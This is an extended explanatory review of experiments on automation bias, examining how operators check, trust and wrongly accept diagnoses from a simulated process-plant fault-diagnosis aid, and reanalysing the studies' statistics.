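In the new experiment, AFIRA reported and correctly diagnosed all ten training faults for half of the participants. For the other half, it missed two of the ten but diagnosed the rest correctly. No alarm sounded for the missed faults, so participants could find them only by noticing that the readings were drifting. To make sure these participants realised that AFIRA had missed faults, the experimenters asked them to record every fault and gave them feedback after each of three 20-minute training units. Bahner and colleagues predicted that in the main session, the missed faults would make people watch the plant more closely between alarms but not check diagnoses more thoroughly.

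The clicks between faults supported the first half of the prediction. While AFIRA reported nothing, participants who had experienced missed faults opened 19.06 readings a minute, about a third more than the 14.43 opened by those who had only been warned. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and it did not change significantly over the first nine faults.

The groups differed much more in omission errors. AFIRA gave no alarm at the tenth fault of the main session, and 80 percent of the participants who had only heard the warning failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18.2 percent of those who had experienced missed faults in training. These percentages fit eight of ten people and two of eleven, so two of the 23 participants seem to be missing from this count. Even with such small groups, chance would rarely produce so large a difference.

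Three faults later AFIRA missed another fault, and this time the two groups were nearly equal, at 22.2 and 18.2 percent. The people who had only heard the warning had caught up with the other group after AFIRA missed one fault in the main session. The other group did not improve, which is some evidence against the thirteenth fault being easier to notice, but it had little room to improve because it had made only two errors at the tenth fault.

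Participants who noticed the first fault the aid missed had not clicked significantly more often beforehand than those who failed to notice it, so these results don't show that opening more readings after one missed fault helps people notice the next. With about 20 people, a real link could easily have gone undetected. Which readings people open may also matter more than how many.

Bahner and colleagues describe fault records and feedback during training only for the group that met faults the aid missed. If the other group did not keep such records, some of the improvement may come from an hour of practice in spotting faults rather than from seeing the aid fail.

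In checking AFIRA's diagnoses, however, the two groups opened about the same share of the relevant parameters before sending a repair order. When AFIRA gave its wrong diagnosis at the fourteenth and last fault, 74 percent of all participants accepted it, and the proportion was nearly the same in both groups.

Even the participants who had trained with a flawless aid had worked through two faults that the aid missed before it gave the wrong diagnosis. The second miss came just before that diagnosis, yet three quarters of the participants still followed the diagnosis.

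### Why the caution stays with the function that failed

The table shows both training experiments. Each row compares participants who experienced a failure of the aid with participants who had only been told that it might fail.

| Failure in training | Readings opened between faults | Checking of diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | no increase | more thorough |
| Missed faults | 19.06 against 14.43 a minute | no increase |

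After a failure, people increased only the kind of checking that guarded against the failure they had experienced. If the failure had simply made them trust the aid less, we would expect both kinds of checking to rise in both experiments.

It is sensible for operators to change what they check according to how the aid failed. Suppose the aid in the gas plant fails to report a leak, and the operator finds it by chance. She now knows that the plant can have a fault even when the aid reports none, so she has a reason to look at the tank levels between alarms. She has learned much less about whether the aid names the right cause when it does report a fault, because software can be good at detecting faults and bad at diagnosing them, or the reverse. If the aid instead wrongly names a valve as the cause of a fault, she has a reason to open the flow reading before she sends the next repair order,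 but no particular reason to monitor the plant between alarms.

Researchers who study simple alarms similarly distinguish compliance from reliance. An operator complies with an alarm when she acts because it has sounded, and relies on it when she takes no precautions because it is silent. According to Bahner and colleagues, several studies suggest that false alarms and missed alarms affect these two responses differently, though whether the two responses are fully independent is still debated. The Berlin experiments extend the distinction to an aid that also names a cause and recommends a repair.

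Some evidence points the other way. Bahner and colleagues cite a 1996 process control study by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray, in which distrust spread from one function of a system to another. The two findings may be compatible, because Muir and Moray's result concerns distrust, while Bahner and colleagues counted clicks. After missing a fault, someone might think less of the whole aid but change only the habit that had proved dangerous. Bahner and colleagues report no ratings of trust in the separate functions, so their data don't show whether participants judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately or merely learned a routine for one of them.

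The argument also depends on two findings of no difference, in samples of 24 and 23 people. With so few people, a modest spillover from one kind of checking to the other could have gone undetected in both. Participants' acceptance of the wrong diagnosis is less likely to be explained by sample size, because nearly three quarters of them made the error and the groups hardly differed.

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid performs. An operator who has practised only with wrong diagnoses may still trust an alarm panel too much when it shows no alarm.

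The 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the eleven participants who had experienced the aid missing faults in training still overlooked the next fault it missed. They also suggest that a warning is not enough, given how many warned participants made both kinds of error. But a fall from eight errors in ten people to two in eleven is a large improvement, and a training designer who took the review to mean that training makes no difference would lose that benefit.

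### Trained on one failure, tested on another a week later

In both Berlin training experiments, AFIRA failed in training shortly before the main session. A later experiment left a week between training and the main session, and compared misdiagnoses with missed faults. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process plant with automation that repaired faults. The automation was fully reliable for some, sometimes misdiagnosed faults for others, and sometimes failed to detect faults for the rest. In the main session, all of them worked for three hours and encountered both a misdiagnosis and a missed fault.

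People trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when the automation misdiagnosed a fault. This agrees with the Berlin finding that experience of missed faults does not protect people from wrong diagnoses. It is also better evidence that people's caution is specific to the type of failure they had experienced, because everyone met the same two failures in the test, long after the training.

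Bias also led to many more operator errors when the automation misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. In the Berlin experiment, too, 74 percent of operators accepted the wrong diagnosis, whereas about half overlooked the first missed fault and about a fifth overlooked the second. A plausible reason is that when the automation misses a fault, the operator sees the plant go wrong but has no explanation, while a misdiagnosis gives her both an explanation and a repair.

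The experiments differ on how badly practice with missed faults prepares people for a misdiagnosis. In Bahner's Berlin experiment, participants who had met missed faults accepted the wrong diagnosis about as often as those who had seen a flawless aid. In the later experiment, they showed more bias than the other participants. Perhaps they had learned that the automation was weak at detecting faults, and concluded that they could believe it once it did detect one. If so, training with only one kind of failure could make people more vulnerable to another kind, as well as leaving them unprepared for it. However, Bahner's participants could have drawn the same conclusion, and their errors do not suggest that they did.

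Differences in trust between the three training groups disappeared during the test session a week after training, as trust soon came to depend on the automation's current behavior. The Berlin group had AFIRA fail at the start of the main session to study how quickly trust changes in this way and whether checking changes with it.

### One early failure and twenty correct diagnoses

For the second experiment of 2012, Manzey and colleagues recruited 88 engineering students, who came on three separate days. The students practised running the plant by hand on the first day and took a 45-minute skills test on the second. Only those who passed went on to the third day, when they practised briefly with AFIRA and all its diagnoses were correct. The researchers had randomly assigned the students to four groups of 22.

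Two of the four groups received a wrong diagnosis at the first fault, followed by five correct diagnoses in one group and twenty in the other. The remaining two groups had the same runs of five and twenty correct diagnoses without the early failure. Every participant received a wrong diagnosis at the end. For half of them it was the second they had seen, and for the other half it was the first failure, meaning the first wrong diagnosis after only correct ones.

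To see how trust and checking changed over time, the researchers compared the two groups with the long runs. These participants worked for four blocks of 30 minutes, with five correct diagnoses in each. They rated their trust in AFIRA on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end of the session. The researchers hid this question among 17 others about the plant and its subsystems so that participants would not guess what the study was about.

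Both groups began with fairly high trust. In the group without an early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell sharply after the wrong diagnosis at the end, to slightly below its starting level. In the group with the early failure, trust dropped steeply at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It rose slowly over the next ten but did not reach the other group's level, and it dropped again after the second failure, though less than after the first.

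Checking did not follow the same course. The group with the early failure opened 97.4 percent of the necessary parameters over the twenty correct diagnoses, and the other group opened 92.0 percent. The difference was there from the beginning and did not change significantly over the two hours. Reichenbach and colleagues report the test for change over the four blocks in their shorter paper on the same experiment, and the result was far from significant. The groups' verification times did not differ either, so the more careful group seems to have checked more parameters without taking much longer.

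If a fault has three necessary items on average, the twenty faults in a two-hour session have 60. Participants in the group with the early failure skipped between one and two of these on average, and those in the other group skipped nearly five, so the gap of 5.4 percentage points amounts to about three checks per participant. Any one of these checks could have exposed a wrong diagnosis, but for most faults both groups checked everything the researchers considered necessary.

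Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects feelings. Trust slowly recovers, while checking stays near its maximum. They add that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the trust lost through one failure. The timing of the ratings does not quite support that number. The last rating before the second failure came after 15 correct diagnoses, when trust was still lower than in the other group, and the next came after AFIRA had failed again. It is safer to say only that 15 correct diagnoses were not enough to close the gap.

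We can also explain the steady checking without assuming that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. A participant who saw the aid fail at the first fault may have decided to follow the instruction exactly and check every diagnosis. Once this had become a routine of a few clicks, she had no need to reconsider it. Her trust rating could then gradually rise as AFIRA kept being right, because she was rating AFIRA and not her routine. If so, the early failure worked by making people take the instruction seriously, and it might have less effect where nobody has given such an instruction or where a check takes minutes.

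The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, which tested whether the difference in checking mattered. Participants who had seen the aid fail early on accepted this diagnosis in 2 of 44 cases, and the others did so in 9 of 44. The table gives the four groups separately.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 of 22 accepted it | 3 of 22 accepted it |
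| Early failure | 0 of 22 accepted it | 2 of 22 accepted it |

The difference between 2 and 9 is statistically significant in the test that Manzey and colleagues used, which gives a probability below 3 percent that chance alone would produce it. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 5 percent. The result is believable, especially since it is in the same direction as the checking data, but two or three different decisions would have changed whether the difference was significant.

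Nearly all of the difference in errors comes from the short runs. After five correct diagnoses, none of the students with an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with six of those without one. After twenty, two students with an early failure accepted it, compared with three without. The evidence that careful checking lasts comes from the groups with twenty, where students with an early failure still checked more but were hardly any better at catching the wrong diagnosis. The numbers are far too small to show that the protection had worn off. However, the experiment demonstrated fewer errors only about half an hour after the early failure, and its evidence of lasting vigilance is limited to students' clicks.

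### Two feedback loops

Manzey and colleagues explain these results with two feedback loops. In the positive loop, the aid gives a correct diagnosis, so the operator trusts it a little more and checks the next diagnosis a little less. Because the aid is nearly always right, skipping the check saves her effort and usually has no bad consequences, which encourages her to skip more. The researchers compare this self-reinforcing loop to "learned carelessness". In the negative loop, the aid fails, so the operator trusts it less and goes back to checking. The researchers expected the negative loop to be much stronger, so that one failure would outweigh many correct diagnoses.

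In the gas plant, an operator who has seen a month of correct diagnoses would be well into the positive loop, trusting the aid more and checking it less. A single wrong diagnosis that led her to replace a working valve would put her into the negative loop, and she would check more.

The negative loop fits the data well. After an early failure, trust fell, checking was higher and fewer people accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. The order of events also fits, since the researchers decided at random who would meet the failure. However, they did not report how many people accepted the early wrong diagnosis and how many caught it. It would be useful to know whether operators become careful because they accepted a wrong diagnosis or simply because they saw the aid make a mistake. If seeing the mistake is enough, a training course could show it without letting anyone make an error.

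The positive loop predicts that over a run of correct diagnoses, trust will rise, checking will fall, and commission errors will become more frequent. Only the first prediction held. Trust rose in the group without an early failure, but checking, as measured by the necessary score, did not change significantly over the four blocks. Commission errors were made by 5 of 44 participants after twenty correct diagnoses and by 6 of 44 after five. Among those experiencing their first aid failure, the rate was lower after the longer run.

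Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of an effect was "somewhat contrary to expectations", but still write that the two loops determined how much people checked and how likely they were to accept the wrong diagnosis. The data support this for only one of the loops, because correct diagnoses raised trust without a corresponding change in checking or errors.

The experiment was not a strong test of the positive loop, though. With 44 people at each length, it had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the error rate doubled from 14 to 27 percent. The loop may also have had much of its effect before the first block began. Everyone had just practised with a faultless AFIRA and rated it as fairly trustworthy, and the group without an early failure was already checking less than the other in the first block. If people settle into a level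 of checking during the first few diagnoses, comparing five diagnoses with twenty starts too late to show it.

The relevant score fell in the first experiment of 2012, possibly because the positive loop reduced the checks that mattered least, though practice could also explain the fall.

Manzey and colleagues also raise the limitation of time. Outside the laboratory, these effects usually develop over months and years, but the experiment lasted only a couple of hours. An operator who has accepted a thousand correct diagnoses may check far less than a student who has seen twenty. She may also have forgotten the early failure that made her careful, or she may still tell new colleagues about it. The Berlin experiments were too short to test these possibilities.

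## What else changes how much operators check?

Seeing the aid fail made students check its diagnoses more thoroughly. The Berlin group also varied how much of the repair the aid carried out, how much work a check took, and how long the students had been awake.

### Aids that do more of the work

The degree of automation is how much of the work, from diagnosis to repair, the aid takes over. In the first of their 2012 experiments, Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned 56 engineering students to four groups of 14. One group worked by hand throughout. The other three each used a different version of AFIRA for the middle three blocks: one gave only a diagnosis, one added a list of actions, and one gave a diagnosis and carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it.

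The researchers expected that more automation would improve performance but make students check less and accept the wrong diagnosis more often. They were right about performance. In the opening block, when everyone worked by hand, the four groups' first repair order was correct for 81 to 87 percent of faults. With any of the aids, students then got almost every first order right, while the group without an aid improved only to 91 percent.

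| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and advice | Diagnosis, advice and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from alarm to correct repair order | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time oxygen was out of range during faults | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

The most automated aid kept the oxygen in range for longer because it controlled the oxygen itself. Students who used it also started making their carbon dioxide entries on time as soon as it came on, and their workload ratings fell the most.

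The first row of the table is harder to explain. All three aids named the cause in the same way, yet students with the most automated one sent the correct order about eight seconds sooner. Manzey and colleagues conclude that these students accepted the diagnosis more quickly. Verification time also differed significantly between the most and the least automated aid. The paper does not report the average verification times, which must have been close to the averages in the first row.

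Some of the eight seconds may have nothing to do with checking. Students with the most automated aid confirmed the diagnosis, while the others had to find the right order in the maintenance menu, and verification time includes that search. But if the search adds time, the difference should appear whenever researchers compare these aids. In the Berlin group's experiment on sleep loss, described below, verification time did not differ significantly between the 16 students who used the diagnosis-only aid and the 16 who used the most automated one. With groups this small, either result could be due to chance.

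Neither the necessary score nor the number of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis differed significantly between the three aids. This was unexpected, because the type of aid had mattered in two earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues describe. Sarter and Schroeder gave some pilots an aid that only identified the kind of icing, and others an aid that also recommended a response. Wrong information harmed performance more when it came with a recommendation. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found something similar for military command decisions, where wrong advice did the most harm if the aid recommended one best option.

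A recommendation may add less in AutoCAMS, because students had learned which repair belongs to which fault. Anyone who believed the diagnosis already knew what to do. Two of the aids showed a list of actions with the diagnosis, but the list added no evidence about whether the diagnosis was right.

### When a check takes more work

Manzey and colleagues also predicted that students would check less when checking took more effort, and the results supported this. The table gives the average necessary scores for the 18 correctly diagnosed faults, grouped by how much work it took to verify the diagnosis. The last column, calculated from those scores, gives the share of diagnoses that students did not check fully, assuming they never skipped more than one item per fault.

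| Complexity | Needed to verify the diagnosis | Necessary score | Not fully checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 readings | 97.6% | about 5% |
| Medium | 3 or 4 readings | 93.1% | 21 to 28% |
| High | 2 readings and 2 interventions | 91.1% | about 36% |

The necessary score fell by 6.5 percentage points from the simplest to the most complex faults, but this understates the change, because one skipped item lowers the score only half as much on the most complex faults. On these assumptions, students left about one check in twenty incomplete for the simplest faults and more than one in three for the most complex. If those who skipped one intervention always skipped the other as well, the figure for the most complex faults would be about 18 percent, still several times the figure for the simplest.

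The aids made a difference only for the most complex faults, where students with the most automated aid completed significantly fewer steps than the other two groups. Most of them opened the necessary readings but tended to skip the interventions. For a fault that could be either a stuck valve or a defective sensor, a student would look at the flow meter and the tank level, then confirm the diagnosis without trying to close the valve, so she could not tell which was responsible.

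Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students got used to the aid doing all the manual control after a repair order, so they stopped using manual control before the order as well. Testing a valve probably also took them more extra effort. The other two groups already had to open the manual control menu for every fault, to keep the air within limits during the repair, but students with the most automated aid had no other reason to open it.

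Students who used the most automated aid were the least inclined to test a valve by hand, and they may also have lost some practice at doing so. In the last block, when everyone worked by hand again, they kept the oxygen in range slightly less well than they had in the first block, while students who had used the two less automated aids did better than before. The difference was significant only when the researchers combined the two less automated groups, so the evidence is weak.

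### When checking costs no time

The experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which used an earlier automated version of the same simulation, suggests the opposite. At the lowest level of automation, operators had a computerised guide to finding faults. At the medium level, the software diagnosed the fault and advised on the repair, and at the highest level it also carried out the repair, subject to the operator's approval or veto. In 10 percent of the trials, the support failed completely and operators had to identify the fault themselves. This slowed them down more at the medium level than at the highest, which Lorenz and colleagues had not expected.

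The records of what operators looked at suggested that this was because operators who did not have to carry out the repair used the time to assess the fault. According to Manzey and colleagues, they spent longer cross-checking the diagnoses than operators at the medium level. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a highly automated aid can help people understand a fault better if they can get the information easily.

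Manzey and colleagues point out that the two levels differed in time pressure. At the highest level, the software waited a fixed time before starting the repair so that the operator could veto it, and she could not shorten the wait by agreeing sooner. If the wait was 20 seconds, she could spend 15 of them reading flow meters without delaying the repair. At the medium level, she had to start the repair herself, so 15 seconds of reading delayed it by 15 seconds while the cabin air got worse. Checking also delays the repair with every version of the Berlin aid, including the most automated one, which acts as soon as the operator confirms.

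The fixed period could therefore explain why operators at the highest level checked for longer. It explains less well why they coped better when the support failed, since those trials had no repair to veto. They may have learned more about the faults by checking more, but Manzey and colleagues also note strong practice effects that make the levels hard to compare.

Other experiments don't settle whether more automation makes operators check less. In one on fault management in a simulated process plant, people with an aid looked at less information than people working by hand, but how much they looked at didn't differ between a highly automated aid and a moderately automated one. Members of the Berlin group and American colleagues later pooled 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. Eleven of them had some measure of how well operators kept track of the system, counting signs such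 as commission errors. Awareness of the system was poorer with more automation in five, no different in four and better in two. The first 2012 experiment is among the five, and the sleep-loss experiment is among the four.

A higher degree of automation seems to have two opposing effects on checking. It gives operators more time to check but fewer reasons to touch the system. Which effect is stronger may depend on details such as a waiting period, which designers can change without altering the degree of automation.

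### A night without sleep

The Berlin group published its experiment on sleep loss in 2011. Of the 32 engineering students who took part, half used the diagnosis-only aid and half used the most automated one. Each student worked two sessions a week apart, one from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and the other from 4 to 8 a.m., and half of them had the night session first. Students had to get up at 8 a.m. before both sessions, which the group checked with a motion recorder, so they had been awake for about 20 hours when the night session began. Each session had the same five blocks as the first 2012 experiment.

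The students were tired at night. They rated their sleepiness at 4.67 on a seven-point scale, against 2.44 by day, and reacted more slowly in a simple test. They relied less on the aid when tired, although the researchers had considered, from Hockey's theory of stress, that they might rely on it more to save effort.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary parameters opened | 92% | 97% |
| Verification time | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
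| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The tired operators seem to have checked more carefully, because they opened more of the necessary readings as well as taking longer to verify. The longer time alone could simply mean that tiredness slowed them down. The kind of aid made no significant difference to any of the three results.

The researchers think the students knew they were more likely to make mistakes and tried harder to avoid them. They cite other research in which people who had gone without sleep took fewer risks. They also suggest that checking may have helped the students stay awake, in which case the effect might be limited to work that is otherwise undemanding. The students rated their effort higher at night, but the experiment didn't measure why they tried harder, so it can't separate the two explanations. People may also try harder during one unusual night in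 a laboratory than on a regular night shift.

The extra care had drawbacks. By day, students clicked the connection icon faster with the aid (about 1.9 seconds) than when they worked by hand (2.0 seconds). At night, their responses slowed as the session went on, even with the aid, though their regular carbon dioxide entries did not get worse. In the last block, when students had to go back to diagnosing faults by hand, those who had used the most automated aid had more trouble at night than by day.

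The evidence on errors is weaker than the evidence on checking. All 32 students worked both by day and by night, so the researchers could compare each student's checking by day with her checking by night. But each student received only one wrong diagnosis, always near the end of the second session, so the researchers could compare errors only between two groups of 16. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as 7 errors against 1 about 4 percent of the time.

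The two groups also differed in their earlier experience with the aid. Students who received the wrong diagnosis by day had first used the aid a week earlier, at four in the morning. If they learned less about the aid or the plant that night because they were exhausted, they might have made more errors later. If they instead got into the habit of checking carefully, we would expect them to have made fewer. An experiment with wrong diagnoses in both sessions could have compared the same people tired and rested, but the first wrong diagnosis would have made them more careful in the second session.

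### Small differences in checking and large differences in errors

Students checked 92 percent of the necessary items by day and 97 percent at night, which is a small difference. At three necessary items per fault, they skipped about four of the 54 items in a session by day and between one and two at night. Yet seven of the 16 students who met the wrong diagnosis by day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 who met it at night. In the second 2012 experiment, the students who had seen an early failure also had a slightly higher score and made far fewer errors.

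The experiments don't show that the few extra checks prevented the errors. The researchers changed the students' sleep or their experience of the aid, and checking and errors both changed with it. Tired students also took longer over each diagnosis and said they tried harder, so they may have read the same numbers more attentively. To isolate the effect of checking, an experimenter would have to vary the checking itself, for example by making half of the students open every necessary reading before they could confirm a diagnosis.

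The average score also predicts errors poorly across experiments. In the first 2012 experiment, students with an aid opened 93.5 percent of the necessary parameters, and 18 of 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis. In the second, those without an early failure opened 92.0 percent across twenty correct diagnoses, and only 3 of 22 accepted the wrong one. The planted faults may not have been equally hard to detect, which would be enough to make error rates differ between groups with similar scores.

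An average can also hide large differences between people. A group can score 92 percent because everyone skips an occasional check, or because half of its members check everything and the other half skip about one item in six. In the second group, a wrong diagnosis would be more dangerous for the members who skip checks.

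## How well does incomplete checking predict accepting a wrong diagnosis?

Skipping a check does no harm as long as the aid is right, so to find out whether it is dangerous, researchers have to compare the operators who accepted the planted wrong diagnosis with those who rejected it. They can look at how each group checked the earlier, correct diagnoses to see whether the operators who later erred had already been checking less. They can also look at which readings each group opened at the critical fault, where the diagnosis was wrong, to see whether a reading they didn't open explains the error.

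The two comparisons can disagree, because an operator who usually checks everything may skip the flow meter when the aid is wrong, and one who usually checks little may happen to open it. A supervisor trying to spot risky habits before an accident needs to know whether earlier checking predicts errors, while a designer studying why operators follow wrong advice needs to know what they looked at when they followed it.

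### Error rates and scores in five experiments

In the table, each pair of scores gives the people who accepted the wrong diagnosis first and those who rejected it second.

| Experiment | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | Score on earlier faults | Score at the critical fault | Errors after a complete check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses in training (2008) | 5 of 24 (21%) | lower for those who erred | – | a minority |
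| Missed faults in training (2008) | 17 of 23 (74%) | 49% against 89% | averages not published | about 20%, or 3 to 4 of 17 |
| Sleep loss, day group (2011) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 75.5% against 94.9%, critical fault included | 61.5% against 100% | not published; at most 4 of 7 |
| First experiment of 2012, with an aid | 18 of 42 (43%) | not published | no significant difference | 11 of 18 |
| Second experiment of 2012 | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | not published | not published | 5 of 11 |

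The 49 and 89 percent are shares of the relevant parameters, and the other scores are shares of the necessary ones. The "at most 4" is calculated from the average score of 61.5 percent. Seven scores with that average add up to 430.5 percent, so no more than four of the seven people can have opened all the necessary parameters.

The error rates range from one in eight to three in four, although the experiments used nearly the same simulation. The samples, the planted faults and the students' earlier experience with the aid all differed, so the rates are weak evidence of how often operators in general would accept a wrong diagnosis. Comparisons within one experiment are more useful, because all the participants faced the same wrong diagnosis.

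### Earlier checking as a predictor

The best evidence that earlier checking predicts the error comes from Bahner and colleagues. Of their 23 students, 17 accepted the wrong diagnosis and six rejected it. Over the first nine faults, which AFIRA had all diagnosed correctly, the 17 opened an average of 49 percent of the relevant parameters, compared with 89 percent for the six. The wrong diagnosis came five faults later, so a researcher could have ranked the students by risk after the ninth fault. The gap did not change significantly over the nine faults, which suggests that the students' habits differed from the start.

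Bahner and colleagues report the result as F(1,21) = 15.01. F compares the difference between the groups with the spread within them, and 21 is the number of people minus the number of groups. Two simple formulas turn F into measures of size:

- share of the variation in scores that goes with the error = F ÷ (F + 21) = 15.01 ÷ 36.01 = 0.42
- d, the gap between the groups in standard deviations = √F × √(1/17 + 1/6) = 3.87 × 0.47 = 1.8

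Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large. With a d of 1.8 and roughly bell-shaped scores, a student who erred would score lower than one who didn't in about nine out of ten randomly chosen pairs.

Even so, the score would be of limited use for judging individuals in this group. On the same assumption, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify about 19 of the 23 students correctly, while predicting that every student would err would be correct for 17. The score would be most useful for identifying the few careful students, which may be worth knowing but is not what a supervisor usually wants from such a measure.

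The result also doesn't show that skipping readings caused the errors, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to check less. They divided the students afterwards by whether they had erred. A student who didn't fully understand the plant might have opened few readings because she didn't know which ones mattered, and accepted the wrong diagnosis for the same reason. The experiment had no group without an aid, so it doesn't show how many students could have diagnosed the last fault themselves.

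Only the checking of diagnoses was related to accepting the wrong one. The students who accepted it had opened about as many readings between faults as those who rejected it, and had overlooked about as many of the faults that AFIRA failed to report. Bahner and colleagues conclude that errors of commission (accepting a wrong diagnosis) and omission (overlooking an unreported fault) are independent. The smaller group had only six people, so a moderate link could have gone undetected, but the conclusion agrees with their finding that experience of missed faults improved one kind of checking and not the other.

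The sleep-loss experiment points in the same direction. The analysis covered only the 16 students who met the wrong diagnosis by day, because just one of the 16 at night had accepted it. The seven who accepted it by day had opened 75.5 percent of the necessary parameters, and the other nine had opened 94.9 percent. But these averages include the critical fault as a fourth block, alongside the three blocks with correct diagnoses, so they combine earlier checking, which could predict the error, with checking during the critical fault, which could help explain it. If each block counted equally, removing the critical fault leaves averages of about 80 percent for the seven and about 93 percent for the nine. The remaining gap of 13 points is two thirds of the published gap.

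The researchers also report that the students who erred checked less and less over time, while the others stayed careful. If so, a minority showed the positive feedback loop that did not appear in the group averages of the second experiment of 2012. The evidence is weak, however, because the statistical test again included the critical fault, where the two groups differed most. The result could have been significant even if both groups had checked steadily until then.

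Manzey and colleagues did not publish earlier checking scores separately for the participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis in their two 2012 experiments. For the first experiment, they did compare how long students had spent on each reading during the correct diagnoses, and found no difference between those who later accepted the wrong diagnosis and those who did not.

They also infer that some people are more prone to automation bias than others, because almost all the students in the second experiment who had not seen an early failure neglected some checks, yet only a minority accepted the wrong diagnosis. People may well differ in this way, but these figures don't show it. If every student had the same 20 percent chance of accepting any wrong diagnosis, about nine of the 44 would still have accepted this one. Researchers need repeated measurements to separate a stable weakness from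 bad luck, so the steady gap over nine faults in the 2008 experiment is better evidence that people differ.

### Why the estimates are unstable

The table below applies the same formulas to the three comparisons for which the group published an F value. The last column gives an approximate 95 percent range for d.

| Comparison of those who erred with those who did not | F | Share of variation | d | Range for d |
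|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant score on earlier faults (2008) | 15.01 | 42% | 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Necessary score, critical fault included (2011) | 5.36 | 28% | 1.2 | 0.1 to 2.2 |
| Time per reading at the critical fault (first experiment of 2012) | 12.13 | 26% | 1.1 | 0.4 to 1.7 |

The ranges are very wide. The 2011 result is compatible with a gap too small to notice in practice and with one so large that the two groups would hardly overlap.

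One reason is that each participant either makes a commission error or doesn't, so the study gets only one observation per person. If seven of 16 people err, the true rate for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 70 percent. For 18 of 42, the range is 28 to 59 percent.

The comparison of scores depends most on the smaller group, which had six people in the 2008 experiment and seven in 2011. At the critical fault in 2011, the seven averaged 61.5 percent. One person opening everything instead of nothing would have raised that average by 14 points.

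Statistically significant differences between small groups also tend to be overestimates. With seven people against nine, a difference must reach a d of about 1.1 to be significant. If the true gap were half a standard deviation, the experiment would usually have missed it, and any significant gap it did find would have been at least twice the true size. The real effects are probably smaller than those in the table, although the 2008 effect is large enough to remain substantial even if it is considerably overestimated.

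A more reliable answer would need many more people. Suppose half of careless checkers and a quarter of careful ones accept a wrong diagnosis. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, an experimenter would need about 58 people of each kind. Each student in these experiments needed hours of training before the session, which partly explains why nobody in the group ran a study of that size for this purpose.

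### What people opened at the critical fault

Operators' earlier checking habits are only indirect evidence of what they checked when they accepted a wrong diagnosis. In the 2008 experiment, about 80 percent of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had left out at least one reading they needed to refute it. In the 2011 day group, the seven who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened 61.5 percent of the necessary items, while all nine who rejected it had opened every one. Both results are consistent with the simple explanation that people accept wrong diagnoses because they don't check the necessary information.

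The first experiment of 2012 did not show that incomplete checking predicts accepting a wrong diagnosis. Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis and those who rejected it did not differ significantly in their necessary scores. Eleven of the 18 who accepted it had opened everything they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

This is awkward because the two experiments were very similar. They used the same simulation and the same number of correct diagnoses on the day, and almost the same share of students erred. The main difference was that the 2011 students had worked a full session with the aid a week earlier. They may have had more time to become careless, which would explain why more of them skipped readings.

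The 2011 and 2012 results may also conflict less than they appear to. Up to four of the seven students in 2011 (57 percent) could have made a complete check, close to the 11 of 18 (61 percent) in 2012. In that case, the low 2011 average would come from the other three, who would have opened almost nothing. The group did not publish the individual scores, so we can't tell whether this happened or whether all seven skipped about a third of their items.

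Another problem with using the scores at the critical fault as an explanation is that a high score can result from catching the error. In the 2008 and 2011 experiments and the first 2012 experiment, students who noticed that something was wrong had to find the real cause before they could reject the diagnosis, and the readings they opened to do so counted towards their scores. For example, an operator might open the flow meter first, see that the flow is far too low, and then check the tank level and the pressure graph to find out why. She would score 100 percent, but she would have completed the check because she had already caught the error. Some of the perfect scores in the 2011 group may have come about this way. If so, the gap of 38.5 points overstates how much thorough checking protected people.

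The second 2012 experiment avoided this problem because it ended when the student decided whether to accept the diagnosis, but the group did not publish the scores that students who rejected it had at that point.

### Errors after incomplete checks, and incomplete checks that lead to errors

For the critical fault, the group mostly published how many of the people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had checked incompletely. In the second experiment of 2012, six of the 11 students who accepted it had done so. An operator deciding whether to skip a reading needs to know what proportion of people who checked incompletely went on to accept the wrong diagnosis. Calculating that also requires the number who checked incompletely but still caught the wrong diagnosis.

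Reichenbach and colleagues' 2010 report on this experiment and the 2012 article both break down the 11 errors, but neither gives the number of incomplete checks among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis. The next table shows how much the answer depends on that number.

| Incomplete checks among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis | Erred after an incomplete check | Erred after a complete check |
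|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 of 14 (43%) | 5 of 74 (7%) |
| 42 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |

Six of the 11 reported errors followed incomplete checks, but how well incomplete checking predicts error also depends on how many of the 77 who made no error had left something out. If eight had, an error would have been about six times as likely after an incomplete check as after a complete one. If 42 had, it would have been equally likely after either.

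The first row is probably nearer the truth. If each skipped item belonged to a different fault and the groups with only five diagnoses behaved the same way, the necessary scores over the twenty correct diagnoses imply that students left about 16 percent of checks incomplete. At the critical fault, that would be about 14 of the 88 students, including six who accepted the wrong diagnosis. On this rough estimate, skipping something raised the risk considerably, but eight of the 14 still caught the wrong diagnosis.

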